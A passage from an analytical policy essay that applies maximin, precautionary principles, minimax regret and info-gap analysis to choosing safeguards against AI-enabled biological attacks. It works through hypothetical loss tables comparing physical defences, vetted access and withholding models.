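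- Adaptation: the government should collect data and revise its oversight as it learns.

The group concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits would not justify the risks. Maximin does not involve this comparison. According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the full board met on 24 May to discuss and finalise the draft.

Much of this carries over to AI. A developer can set a capability threshold above which a model needs extra safeguards, and tighten or loosen access as evidence comes in. Adaptation works less well when the decision is hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a funder can stop paying for a line of research after an accident.

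### Precautionary principles

Maximin is stronger than most versions of the precautionary principle, though people often treat the two as the same. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI-enabled biological risk, this means that a lack of proof of the danger does not justify delaying such measures. The principle does not help to choose between physical defences, vetted access and withholding, because the dispute is largely about which of them is cost-effective.

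The strongest version forbids any action that poses a serious danger of uncertain probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose objection Selgelid summarises, considers it incoherent because every course of action might lead to serious harm. Genetically modified crops might cause a disaster, but going without them might lead to famines they would have prevented. In the table with the natural pandemic, releasing the models and withholding them could both end in catastrophe, so this version forbids both.

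Sunstein's own version applies only to dangers that are catastrophic and sufficiently likely. That makes it more useful, but someone has to set the probability threshold, and two options can still both carry such dangers. NSABB's working group tried to do without a numerical threshold. It called a risk plausible if there is some scientific evidence that it could occur, even if no one can estimate its probability confidently. It called a precaution reasonable if it balances the values at stake, is proportionate to the risk and is likely to be effective.

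The philosopher Steve Clarke asks what such a moderate principle adds to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already counts plausible and serious risks. Perhaps it guards against treating a risk as zero because nobody has measured it. The official still has to weigh costs against effects.

### When Rawls and Gardiner would use maximin

The best-known defender of maximin wanted it only for special cases. John Rawls relied on it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles that protect the worst-off members of society, but he called it an unusual rule and set conditions for its use. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes them:

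- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy and added that the threats must be credible. He illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are completely unknown, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

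AI-enabled biological risk only partly meets the condition that probabilities be unknown. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where nobody can say anything about the probability, from "bounded" uncertainty, where people can put it within a range. He thinks the pure kind is fairly rare in regulation. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is very wide, but its top, 13%, is far below the 79% at which withholding becomes the best option. A range this wide doesn't allow a confident calculation of expected loss, but it can still give people reason to doubt the option that maximin picks.

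**Little interest in further gains.** Whether this condition holds depends on which step towards a stricter policy is being considered. Physical defences cost 5 units and reduce the worst loss by 500. Vetted access costs 10 more and reduces it by another 200. A chooser could plausibly care little about those costs compared with the reductions. Withholding costs a further 185 and reduces the worst loss by 50, and few people would be indifferent to that cost, least of all patients waiting for a treatment. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the global economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, and expects that applying maximin to climate policy would raise energy prices enough to cause unemployment and poverty.

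**Unacceptable outcomes.** A loss of 1,000 may well be one that a society can hardly accept, which is a reason to adopt some measure. But anyone who finds 300 unacceptable will probably find 250 unacceptable too, so this condition gives no reason to prefer withholding to vetted access.

**Credible threats.** Under Gardiner's extra condition, an official could dismiss as unrealistic the attacker who beats every measure, but that judgement may by itself determine which measure maximin picks. Suppose that attackers differ only in skill, and that 49.5% of them could beat physical defences, 28.5% could also beat vetted access, and 5% could beat even withholding. If the most skilled 5% are credible, maximin picks no new measures. If they are not, the worst loss under withholding falls to 200 and maximin picks withholding. If the official dismisses everyone who could beat vetted access, the worst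 loss under vetted access is only 15, and maximin picks vetted access. The credibility test has become a crude substitute for a probability estimate. The test matters even more when a company or government acts on what it "cannot rule out".

### Sunstein's case for and against the rule

When the conditions hold, one can object that they make maximin trivial. If society can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, nearly any rule will recommend doing so. Sunstein takes this objection seriously because real disputes concern precautions that are expensive or create risks of their own.

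He is less persuaded by economists' standard complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. The complaint usually relies on examples with stated odds, such as a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, but under pure uncertainty the odds are unknown. He concedes that the complaint can succeed where uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is small. This matters for AI-enabled attacks because the dispute about them is largely over small probabilities.

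His most practical objection concerns budgets. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other dangers that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Maximin would have it spend heavily on the catastrophes, perhaps until nothing was left for the other dangers. A table that contains only AI-enabled attacks does not show this problem, because it leaves out what else the money and effort could do.

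Sunstein also notes that two of the classic examples for applying maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Early fears about a technology can later seem unjustified, and giving up a useful technology means losing its benefits, even if nobody ever sees what they would have been.

In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called maximin in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. Yet he has never rejected it completely. He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one would lose by avoiding it. Both questions often have rough answers even when the probabilities are unknown. Where a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent, he favours strong protective measures and accepts that some will turn out to be excessive.

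By these standards there is a good case for moving away from "no new measures", where the worst loss is 1,000 and can be made much smaller for 5 or 15 units. The case for going further, to withholding, is poor. Answering Sunstein's questions requires numbers that measure how much worse one outcome is than another, not just a ranking from best to worst. The table has such numbers, but estimating them for a real policy is most of the work.

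### An attacker who looks for the weak point

Maximin is much better justified when the danger comes from someone trying to do harm. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can guarantee a certain result by minimising the largest possible loss, choosing moves at random where necessary. A competent opponent can prevent the player from doing any better. Planning for the worst is reasonable in such games because the opponent is trying to bring it about.

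Wald treated statistical decisions as a game against nature, but he admitted that nature can hardly wish to maximise anyone's losses. A flood does not search for the lowest part of the river bank the way a burglar looks for an open window.

Whether chance or an attacker decides the route of an attack can change which defence is best. Suppose an attack could take either of two routes and would do 1,000 units of harm if it succeeded. One defence stops 90% of attempts on the first route but only 10% on the second. Another costs the same and stops 40% on each. If chance decides the route, with even odds, the uneven defence has the lower expected loss, 500 against 600. If an attacker picks the route and knows where the weak point is, the uneven defence's expected loss rises to 900, while the even one's stays at 600.

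Weidener and colleagues found that AI providers differ enormously in how often they refuse identical prompts. An average refusal rate would overstate the protection, because an attacker can use the most permissive provider. A filter's score on a fixed set of test questions may also overstate its protection, because a real attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal. These are sound reasons to judge safeguards by how they perform against a determined attacker.

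However, this argument does not justify withholding. It supports pessimism about what an attacker would do, but it does not support assuming that a capable attacker certainly exists, and that assumption is what makes withholding the maximin choice in the original table. Whether such an attacker exists depends mostly on people's motives, training and resources, and nobody arranges those to maximise a government's losses. The argument also does not apply to a natural pandemic.

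Von Neumann's theorem fits even the attacker's own decisions only loosely, because the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. An attacker gains nothing from the 200 units that everyone else loses through withholding. A group that mainly wants publicity or territory may find guns more useful than a virus. When interests conflict only in part, an opponent may not want to do the most harm it could, so a defender does better to predict its behaviour than to assume the worst.

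Attackers also make mistakes, and may get as little out of an AI model as the novices who used an LLM on SecureBio's virology test. The assumption that attacks are well chosen fits a well-funded, well-informed group better than it fits the lone attackers in Righetti's model.

A defensible compromise is to assume a competent, well-chosen attack when filling in the "capable attacker" column, but still assign a probability to such an attacker existing. If people cannot agree on one probability, they can use a range.

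### Maximin over a range of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation in 1989. The chooser considers every probability that seems reasonable, calculates each option's expected loss under each of them, and picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. They derived the rule from conditions weaker than Savage's, and it allows for the preferences that Ellsberg described.

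Suppose a committee agrees only that the probability of a capable attacker lies between 0.1% and 5%.

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 1.0 | 50.00 |
| Physical defences | 5.5 | 29.75 |
| Vetted access | 15.3 | 29.25 |
| Withholding | 200.1 | 202.50 |

Every option does worse as an attacker becomes more likely, so each option's highest expected loss is at 5%. Vetted access has the lowest, at 29.25, narrowly ahead of physical defences at 29.75, and withholding is far behind. This answer is more moderate than ordinary maximin's because the rule still takes into account that an attacker probably does not exist. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the rule would become ordinary maximin and choose withholding again. It would simply minimise expected loss if the range shrank to a single number.

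The rule also works better with a more detailed table. Adding a column for the attacker who beats every measure doesn't change the result if people agree on how often each measure fails. If they disagree about that too, they need a second range, and the result may change. Suppose vetted access might let through as much as 40% of the harm instead of 28.5%, while the figure for physical defences is firm. The highest expected loss for vetted access is then 35, so the rule picks physical defences.

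The top of the range now largely decides the outcome. At 4.5% instead of 5%, physical defences would beat vetted access by 27.3 to 27.8. The bottom of the range has no effect, so a committee member who expects an attacker to be extremely unlikely has no influence on the choice, while one who argues for a higher upper limit can change it. With Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13%, vetted access wins by 52.1 to 69.4. With 0.005% to 1%, the middle half of the answers in Parry and colleagues' survey, physical defences beat no new measures by 9.95 to 10. Neither source gives exactly the estimate the table needs, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on whose range the committee adopts.

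The narrow win for vetted access also has a familiar weakness, because its expected loss is only half a unit lower than that of physical defences at the top of the range but almost ten units higher at the bottom. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested softening this kind of pessimism by giving some weight to the best case as well as the worst. If the committee gave a weight of just 5% to the expected losses at 0.1% and 95% to those at 5%, it would choose physical defences.

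## Applying minimax regret, which limits the cost of a wrong choice

Minimax regret began as a reply to the pessimism of maximin. Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, objected to judging every option only by its worst state. He proposed comparing each option with the best one available in the same state. Regret here means the difference between the two losses, not an emotion.

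In the notation of the last section, the regret of *a* in *s* is *L*(*a*, *s*) minus the smallest loss any option has in *s*. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

### Building the regret table

If there is no capable attacker, the best option is taking no new measures, with a loss of 0, so each option's regret equals its loss. If there is a capable attacker, the best option is withholding, with a loss of 250, so each option's regret is its loss minus 250.

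| Option | Regret, no capable attacker | Regret, capable attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Physical defences | 5 | 250 | 250 |
| Vetted access | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Withholding | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Minimax regret selects vetted access. A government that chooses it loses 15 units unnecessarily if there is no attacker. If there is an attacker, the government loses 50 units more than it would have by withholding.

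Withholding was the maximin choice on the same numbers because the column without an attacker did not affect the result. Under minimax regret, 200 units wasted on an unnecessary restriction count the same as 200 units of harm that a better policy would have prevented.

Minimax regret also still selects vetted access after several changes that upset maximin. If withholding has a loss of 299 with an attacker instead of 250, the largest regret for vetted access falls to 15, which widens its lead. Adding the natural pandemic from the last section leaves vetted access ahead, with a largest regret of 50 against 250 for physical defences. Adding an attacker who beats every measure doesn't change the result, because harm that no option can prevent cancels out when regret is calculated, leaving regrets of 0, 5, 15 and 200 that are already in the table.

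Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, say a main attraction of minimax regret is that it limits the cost of a wrong choice. They also compared it with minimax on random tables with three options and two states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost was 0.329 for minimax regret and 0.343 for minimax. This advantage is modest and assumes that the two states are equally likely.

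### Manski's case for the rule when evidence gives only a range

Suppose 70% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 40% of the whole sample say yes. The true share of yes is then between 40% and 70%, depending on how the other 30% would have answered. Doubling the size of the survey would not narrow this range if 30% still failed to reply. Economists use the term partial identification for cases like this, where the data and some credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a range that more data of the same kind cannot narrow further.

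Much of the evidence on AI-enabled biological risk has this problem. More participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have narrowed its wide interval for the effect of LLMs on novices, but would not have shown what a motivated attacker could do outside a stocked laboratory. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) credits Charles Manski with first distinguishing these two problems for decision makers, in 2000, and describes later work on cases that involve both.

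Analysts often replace a range of possible values with a single number by adding a strong enough assumption. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls the result "incredible certitude", or "dueling certitudes" when rival analysts use different assumptions. He would keep the whole range and treat every value in it as a possible state. In 2021 he and two colleagues took this approach to climate policy, applying minimax regret to a set of climate models because nobody could show which model was best.

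His simplest example has two policies. The benefit of policy A lies between *L*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>A</sub>, and that of policy B between *L*<sub>B</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>. Maximin picks the policy with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret picks the policy with the smaller maximum loss if it turns out to be the wrong choice, which is *U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub> for A and *U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub> for B. If A saves between 0 and 100 lives and B saves between 1 and 5, maximin picks B. Minimax regret picks A, because wrongly choosing A would lose at most 5 lives, while wrongly choosing B could lose 99.

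Rearranging the comparison shows that minimax regret picks the policy whose range has the higher midpoint. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar result for deciding whom to treat, with the choice depending on the midpoint of the bounds.

By the same algebra, minimax regret with two options and two states picks the option with the lower total loss across both states, exactly as if each had a probability of 50%. That midpoint is an odd probability to assign to a capable attacker if everyone thinks one is unlikely. With all four options in the table, vetted access has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a capable attacker is between 4.8% and 79%, so people with a wide range of estimates would agree with the rule's choice, but someone who puts the probability at 1% would not.

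Manski also criticizes the convention in medical research of accepting a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better, regardless of how much each mistake would harm patients. Expected regret multiplies the chance of each mistake by the harm it would do. This matters for anyone who reads the laboratory trial as a reason to do nothing, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the convention doesn't account for the harm of missing it.

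Manski also recommends spreading the risk where possible, by giving some patients one treatment and the rest another. This works because one patient's result does not depend on another's treatment. If the losses in the table were proportional to the share of models under each policy, withholding about 15% of the models and allowing vetted access to the others would reduce the largest regret from 50 to about 43. The losses would not be proportional, though, because an attacker would use a model that the developer had not withheld.

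Manski claims only that minimax regret gives a reasonable choice. Even that needs checking, because Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three options and three states in which no assignment of probabilities to the states gives the minimax-regret choice the lowest expected loss.

### How an option that nobody picks can change the choice

Suppose someone proposes surveillance of everyone with biological training. It causes a loss of 400 units, mostly in privacy. If there is a capable attacker, it stops the attack and also prevents 350 units of loss from other crimes by the same person, so the net loss is 50.

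The best result with an attacker is now 50 instead of 250, which adds 200 to every other option's regret in that column. The largest regret for vetted access rises to 250, while the largest for withholding stays at 200, so the rule selects withholding. Surveillance itself has a largest regret of 400, so nobody using the rule would choose it.

An enthusiast for AI could do something similar by adding a proposal to subsidise the unrestricted use of powerful biological models. Suppose this brings 300 units of medical benefit and, if there is a capable attacker, 1,500 units of harm. Its net losses are then −300 without a capable attacker and 1,200 with one.

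| Option | Largest regret, original options | Largest regret, with surveillance added | Largest regret, with the subsidy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 750 | 950 | 750 |
| Physical defences | 250 | 450 | 305 |
| Vetted access | 50 | 250 | 315 |
| Withholding | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| The added option | – | 400 | 950 |
| Minimax regret picks | Vetted access | Withholding | Physical defences |

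Decision theorists call this menu dependence, or a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The losses of the original four options are the same in all three versions, so it seems their ranking should be too. Maximin and expected loss don't have this problem.

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single cheapest in at least one state, adding a suitable extra option can make it the minimax regret choice. They worry that when planners choose between projects from competing firms, a firm could propose a project only to change the ranking of the others. They also show that when the rule compares three options in pairs across three states, it can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

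The rule's defenders can reply that only certain added options can affect the choice. Minimax regret satisfies an axiom used in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), under which an option that is not strictly best in any state cannot affect the choice unless it is itself chosen. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, this means that nobody can shift the choice by adding a decoy, an option plainly worse than an existing one. The combination of physical defences and vetted access that has losses of 20 and 305 is a decoy, because vetted access dominates it.

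In this table, the surveillance example also depends on the policy's net loss being much smaller if there is an attacker, which is strange. A new option can make withholding beat vetted access only if its own loss with an attacker is below 100. An ordinary safeguard costs the same whether or not there is an attacker, so one that met this condition would cost less than 100 and would win outright itself, instead of making withholding win.

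A more ambitious reply is that the menu of options ought to matter. If a policy could nearly eliminate the harm, a government that accepts 300 units of it is more to blame than if 250 were the lowest achievable. This seems right for judging a government afterwards, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the models, since the government will not adopt surveillance either way.

There is no complete fix that keeps the rule free of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule depends continuously on regrets, never rewards a higher regret and ignores irrelevant options, then with three or more options it amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring each option against the median result in a state instead of the best one, which gives an extreme proposal much less influence. Median regret picks vetted access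 from the original four options and still picks it when surveillance is added, but adding the subsidy changes the choice to physical defences, by 0 to 10.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows the options that set the benchmark for regret to differ from the options actually available. A government could publish a benchmark list of feasible policies before it invites proposals, and calculate every regret against that list. This would stop anyone from manipulating the benchmark later, although people would probably fight over what goes on the list instead.

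### The critique of "least worst regret" in electricity planning

British electricity planners use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". Each year the system operator recommends how much generating capacity the country should secure for a winter several years ahead, weighing the risk of blackouts against the cost of excess capacity. In its 2015 report, the operator considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20. It valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year.

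Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, showed that only two of the 19 scenarios determined the result. One combined slow progress with low demand, where building too much would be most wasteful. The other had a cold winter, where building too little would do the most damage. The rule picked 47.8 gigawatts, the capacity at which the regrets in these two scenarios were equal. Changing the other 17 scenarios would not have affected the result, provided that none became more extreme than these two.

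He proved that this always happens when the decision is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex (bowl-shaped). With Anderson, he later showed that a decision about *n* quantities depends on at most *n* + 1 scenarios under similar conditions. The two scenarios that determined the British figure were minor variants of the main ones. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

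The same thing can happen with AI-enabled attacks. The table below shows each option's regret against capable attackers, grouped by skill as in the last section.

| Option | No attacker | Every measure stops the attacker | Beats physical defences only | Also beats vetted access | Beats every measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 995 | 985 | 800 | 0 |
| Physical defences | 5 | 0 | 990 | 805 | 5 |
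| Vetted access | 15 | 10 | 0 | 815 | 15 |
| Withholding | 200 | 195 | 185 | 0 | 200 |

Withholding is now the better choice under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 200 compared with 815 for vetted access. This result depends on the attacker who can get past vetted access but not withholding, and it would be the same even if such a person were one in a million. So the choice under minimax regret, as under maximin, can change when an analyst divides the same possibilities into more states. This seems a more serious weakness than menu dependence, because the more detailed table is a sensible one to draw.

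Anderson and Zachary's main proposal is to use a little information about probability. Planners define some core scenarios and attach extreme variants to each, assuming that a variant is less likely than its core. They then consider every set of probabilities consistent with this order and choose the option whose highest average regret across those sets is lowest.

In the examples above, a small amount of such information is enough to decide the choice. If a committee agrees only that the probability of a capable attacker is at most 50%, the highest average regret with surveillance as an option is 132.5 for vetted access and 200 for withholding, so vetted access wins again. In the table of attackers' skills, it wins if the committee agrees that the probability of the troublesome kind of attacker is below about 23%. People whose estimates of a small probability differ by a factor of a hundred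 could all accept that limit.

Data in the critique partly answer it. Zachary found that giving all 19 electricity scenarios the same probability would have produced a recommendation of 48.0 gigawatts, and using only the five main ones would have produced 47.7. The extreme scenarios determined the minimax regret recommendation, but it was close to what a more conventional analysis would have recommended. He attributes this to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced and having similarly shaped regret curves. Neither condition holds when one scenario includes a mass-casualty attack and another includes no attack.

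Dominitz and Manski would put the responsibility on whoever lists the states. They say that a realistic list avoids both false certainty and what they call nihilism, which is including so many possibilities that credible information is disregarded. On this view, a credible extreme scenario should affect the answer, and any other should be left off the list. They admit that this leaves "credible" vague. The approach also has no middle option between including a state and excluding it, so a state that only just qualifies counts as much as one that everybody expects.

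### Minimax regret over a range of probabilities

The committee from the last section agreed only that the probability of a capable attacker lies between 0.1% and 5%. Minimax regret can use this range too. For each probability in the range, the analyst finds the option with the lowest expected loss and measures how much more each other option is expected to lose. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) describes an option's largest excess loss across the range as the most one could expect to gain by swapping that option for a rival.

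At 0.1%, the best option is no new measures, with an expected loss of 1.0, and at 5% it is vetted access, with an expected loss of 29.25. An option's shortfall is always greatest at one end of the range, so the analyst only has to check the ends.

| Option | Expected regret at 0.1% | Expected regret at 5% | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 20.75 | 20.75 |
| Physical defences | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
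| Vetted access | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| Withholding | 199 | 173 | 199 |

Physical defences now win, although vetted access won on the original regret table. The result changed because the committee has ruled out any probability of an attacker above 5%. Using no probability information, as the original table did, is equivalent to allowing any probability from 0% to 100%. At 100%, physical defences are 250 units worse than withholding, which eliminated them. At 5% or below, they are at most 4.5 units worse than the best option, whereas vetted access could be 14.3 units worse if an attacker is very unlikely.

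If the bottom of the range stays at 0.1%, vetted access again has the lowest maximum regret once the top rises above about 11.6%. With Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13%, its maximum regret is 13.9, compared with 17.3 for physical defences. With the range of 0.005% to 1% from Parry and colleagues' survey, taking no new measures has by far the lowest maximum regret, at 0.05 compared with 5.0 for the next best option.

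Maximin over the same 0.1% to 5% range chose vetted access by half a unit, because only the top of the range counted. Under minimax regret the bottom counts too, so a committee member who thinks an attack is extremely unlikely has some influence on the result. That seems fairer when some members think the probability is high and others think it is low.

Anyone applying the method should check which definition of regret an analysis uses. *Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) averages the figures in the original regret table using each probability in the range. The largest averages for the four options are then 37.5, 17.25, 16.75 and 199.8, so vetted access narrowly wins with 16.75. This version compares each option with the choice of someone who knows whether an attacker exists, whereas the table above uses the choice of someone who knows only the correct odds. The second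 comparison probably suits a committee better, because its members are arguing about the odds and will not find out who is planning an attack before they decide. Both versions become ordinary minimax regret if the range covers every probability, and both minimise expected loss if it shrinks to a single number.

Halpern and Leung also address the cutoff at the ends of a probability range. Taking 5% fully into account while ignoring 5.1% seems hard to justify, so they give each probability a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the expected regret under that probability by its weight. If the committee considered only 0.1% and 5%, and gave 5% half the weight, the largest weighted regret would be 8.6 for physical defences and 15.0 for vetted access, which reverses the earlier narrow result between the two. The weights can change as evidence arrives, falling for probabilities that fit the evidence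 poorly.

Using a range of probabilities doesn't fully remove menu dependence. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example with probabilities between 25% and 100%, in which a player is indifferent between three actions but, when one is removed, clearly prefers one of the other two. A narrow range makes the problem rarer, because an added option affects the benchmark only if it is the best option at some probability in the range. When the committee had no probabilities, adding mass surveillance moved the choice to withholding. With probabilities up to 5%, adding it doesn't change the choice, because its expected loss is always higher than that of vetted access.

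## Applying info-gap analysis and Robust Decision Making, which seek a tolerable result

Maximin and minimax regret select the best option by some standard, while info-gap analysis and Robust Decision Making (RDM) are used to find an option that stays good enough even if the assumptions behind it are badly wrong.

The economist Herbert Simon called aiming for a good-enough result "satisficing". In the 1950s he described people who decide in advance what would satisfy them, look at options one at a time, and take the first that qualifies. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad point out that info-gap analysis and Robust Decision Making instead compare all the options at once and favour the one that gives a satisfactory result in the widest range of circumstances. This rule is known as robust satisficing.

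### The parts of an info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases where the best available data and models may be far from the truth. An analysis has three parts:

- A best estimate of whatever is uncertain, such as the probability of a capable attacker.
- A growing error, *h*. If *h* is 0, the estimate is exactly right. If *h* is 0.5, the truth may be up to 50% away from the estimate. Nobody has to say how large *h* really is.
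- A loss limit, *C*, which is the largest loss the chooser will accept.

An option's robustness is the largest error at which its loss is still certain to stay within the limit. If *U*(*h*) is the set of states within error *h* of the estimate, the robustness of option *a* is:

*ĥ*(*a*) = max { *h* : max *L*(*a*, *s*) ≤ *C*, over all *s* in *U*(*h*) }

The inner maximum is the worst loss among the states within error *h* of the estimate. The outer maximum, *ĥ*, is the largest *h* at which that loss is still acceptable. An option whose loss exceeds the limit even when the estimate is correct has no robustness. The rule is to choose the option with the largest *ĥ*.

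### Ben-Haim's bioterrorism example

In the lecture *Epidemiology with Uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2023) applies info-gap analysis to a government's response to a biological attack. The government could vaccinate everyone, trace and vaccinate contacts, or impose a quarantine. A simple epidemic model predicts the deaths under each policy, but planners are unsure how many people are susceptible to infection as the outbreak develops.

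He compares a new, high-tech policy, whose best estimate is 600 deaths, with a familiar one, whose best estimate is 630. His figures imply that 30% of infected people die under either policy. Under the new policy, 1,000 people are infected at the start and another 1,000 later. Under the familiar one, 1,300 are infected at the start and 800 later. Only the later infections depend on the uncertain quantity, so an error of *h* can add as many as 300*h* deaths under the new policy but only 240*h* under the familiar one.

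At an error of 50%, both policies lead to 750 deaths. A planner who can tolerate more than 750 deaths should therefore prefer the familiar policy, although its best estimate of deaths is worse. If the limit is 900 deaths, the familiar policy stays within it for errors of up to 113%, compared with 100% for the new policy. The new policy is more robust if the limit is 700, because it stays within that limit for errors of up to 33%, compared with 29% for the familiar policy.

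*An Info-Gap Approach to Policy Selection for Bio-terror Response* (Yoffe and Ben-Haim, 2006), an earlier paper on the same problem, concluded that in general, best-estimated performance has zero robustness. An official who promises no more than the estimated 600 deaths under the new policy will break that promise if the estimate is even slightly too low.

Ben-Haim presents the example as a dilemma about innovation, but his calculation doesn't include familiarity. He applies the same percentage error to both policies, and the familiar one is the better choice at high limits only because fewer of its deaths depend on the uncertain quantity. If planners understand the familiar policy better, they should assume smaller errors for it, which would make it the better choice at some lower limits too.

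### Info-gap analysis of the four options

Suppose a committee's best estimate of *p*, the probability of a capable attacker, is 1%. The highest *p* at which an option still meets the loss limit is the limit minus the option's cost, divided by the harm the option fails to prevent. For physical defences and a limit of 20, that is (20 − 5)/495, or 3.0%.

| Option | Expected loss at *p* = 1% | Highest *p* tolerated, limit of 20 | Highest *p* tolerated, limit of 50 |
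|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 10.0 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Physical defences | 9.95 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Vetted access | 17.85 | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Withholding | 200.5 | Over the limit at any *p* | Over the limit at any *p* |

Physical defences are the most robust option when the limit on expected loss is 20, and vetted access is the most robust when it is 50. The two are equally robust at a limit of 28.6, where both can tolerate a probability of up to 4.8%. This is also their break-even probability, because both have an expected loss equal to the limit there. At the highest probability the most robust option can tolerate, its expected loss equals the limit and every other option's exceeds it. The most robust option is therefore always the one with the lowest expected loss at that probability. A committee with a limit of 20 chooses as if *p* were 3.0%, and one with a limit of 50 chooses as if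 it were 12.3%.

The 1% estimate does not affect the ranking; starting from 0.5% would give the same winner at each loss limit. In this case only the choice of limit determines the winner, so the argument is now about who sets the limit rather than about the probability.

Accepting larger losses can lead a committee to a stricter policy, because a higher limit leaves room for the losses that a strict policy itself causes. Below a limit of about 10, no option qualifies even if the estimate is right. Physical defences rank first from there to 28.6, vetted access up to about 239, and withholding from 239 to 300. Above 300, vetted access also stays within the limit at any probability. Someone who wants strict rules therefore has a reason to argue for a generous limit, and members who don't do the calculations may not notice.

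In some fields, the limit on what counts as tolerable comes from outside the analysis, such as the number of beds in a hospital or the reserves an insurer has to hold. AI-enabled biological risk has no such figure, and a health ministry and a vaccine laboratory would probably propose very different ones. A committee can at least agree on the limit before anyone calculates the results, or publish which option ranks first at every limit so that readers can see how much the choice depends on the limit.

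It also has to say what the limit applies to. In the table above, a limit of 50 applies to the average loss, which allows for the chance that there is no attacker. If there is one, the loss is at least 250 whatever the committee chooses. Ben-Haim's limit applies to deaths after an attack has happened. A similar limit of 300 on the loss with a capable attacker would leave only vetted access and withholding.

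Yoffe and Ben-Haim also consider opportuneness, the chance of a pleasant surprise. Suppose the committee would be delighted with an expected loss of 6. With no new measures, it would get this if *p* turned out to be 0.6% instead of 1%. With physical defences, *p* would have to be as low as 0.2%, and vetted access could never achieve it because the measure itself costs 15. The committee has to weigh this advantage of doing nothing against its lower robustness, and the theory gives no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

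### Sniedovich's objection that this is maximin near a guess

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, calls it "voodoo" decision theory. His main complaints in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2011) are that the robustness formula is a special case of Wald's maximin, which he proved in a 2008 article, and that the formula covers worst cases only near an estimate that may be badly wrong.

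The maximin claim can be checked with a simple game. The chooser names an option and an error *h*, and an opponent then picks any state within that error. The chooser scores *h* if the loss stays within the limit and zero otherwise. A chooser who maximises the worst possible score will name the most robust option and the largest error for which its loss always stays within the limit.

Ben-Haim rejects both complaints. In a 2007 text that Sniedovich quotes, he denied that an info-gap model is a "local analysis of risk", arguing that the set of possible errors keeps expanding, usually without bound. In his 2023 lecture, he still described the approach as having no worst case and as "not min-max analysis".

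Sniedovich is right about the formula, but that matters less than he suggests. Ordinary maximin picks withholding on the original table, while info-gap analysis with a limit of 20 or 50 rejects it immediately. Maximin also needs a complete list of states, whereas info-gap analysis needs an estimate and a limit. The two methods agree if the limit is 250, the smallest worst-case loss of any option, because then only withholding keeps losses within the limit at every probability up to 100%.

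His complaint about the neighbourhood is more serious, and Ben-Haim's reply doesn't resolve it. The set of errors may expand forever, but the calculation stops at the first error that breaks the limit, so larger errors don't affect the result. At a limit of 20, physical defences still meet the limit if *p* is three times the estimate. Whether that is reassuring depends on how wrong the estimate might be, and a factor of three is small compared with the spread of answers in Parry and colleagues' survey of forecasters. To judge this, the committee needs some view of how large the error could plausibly be, but it turned to info-gap analysis because it had no agreed view.

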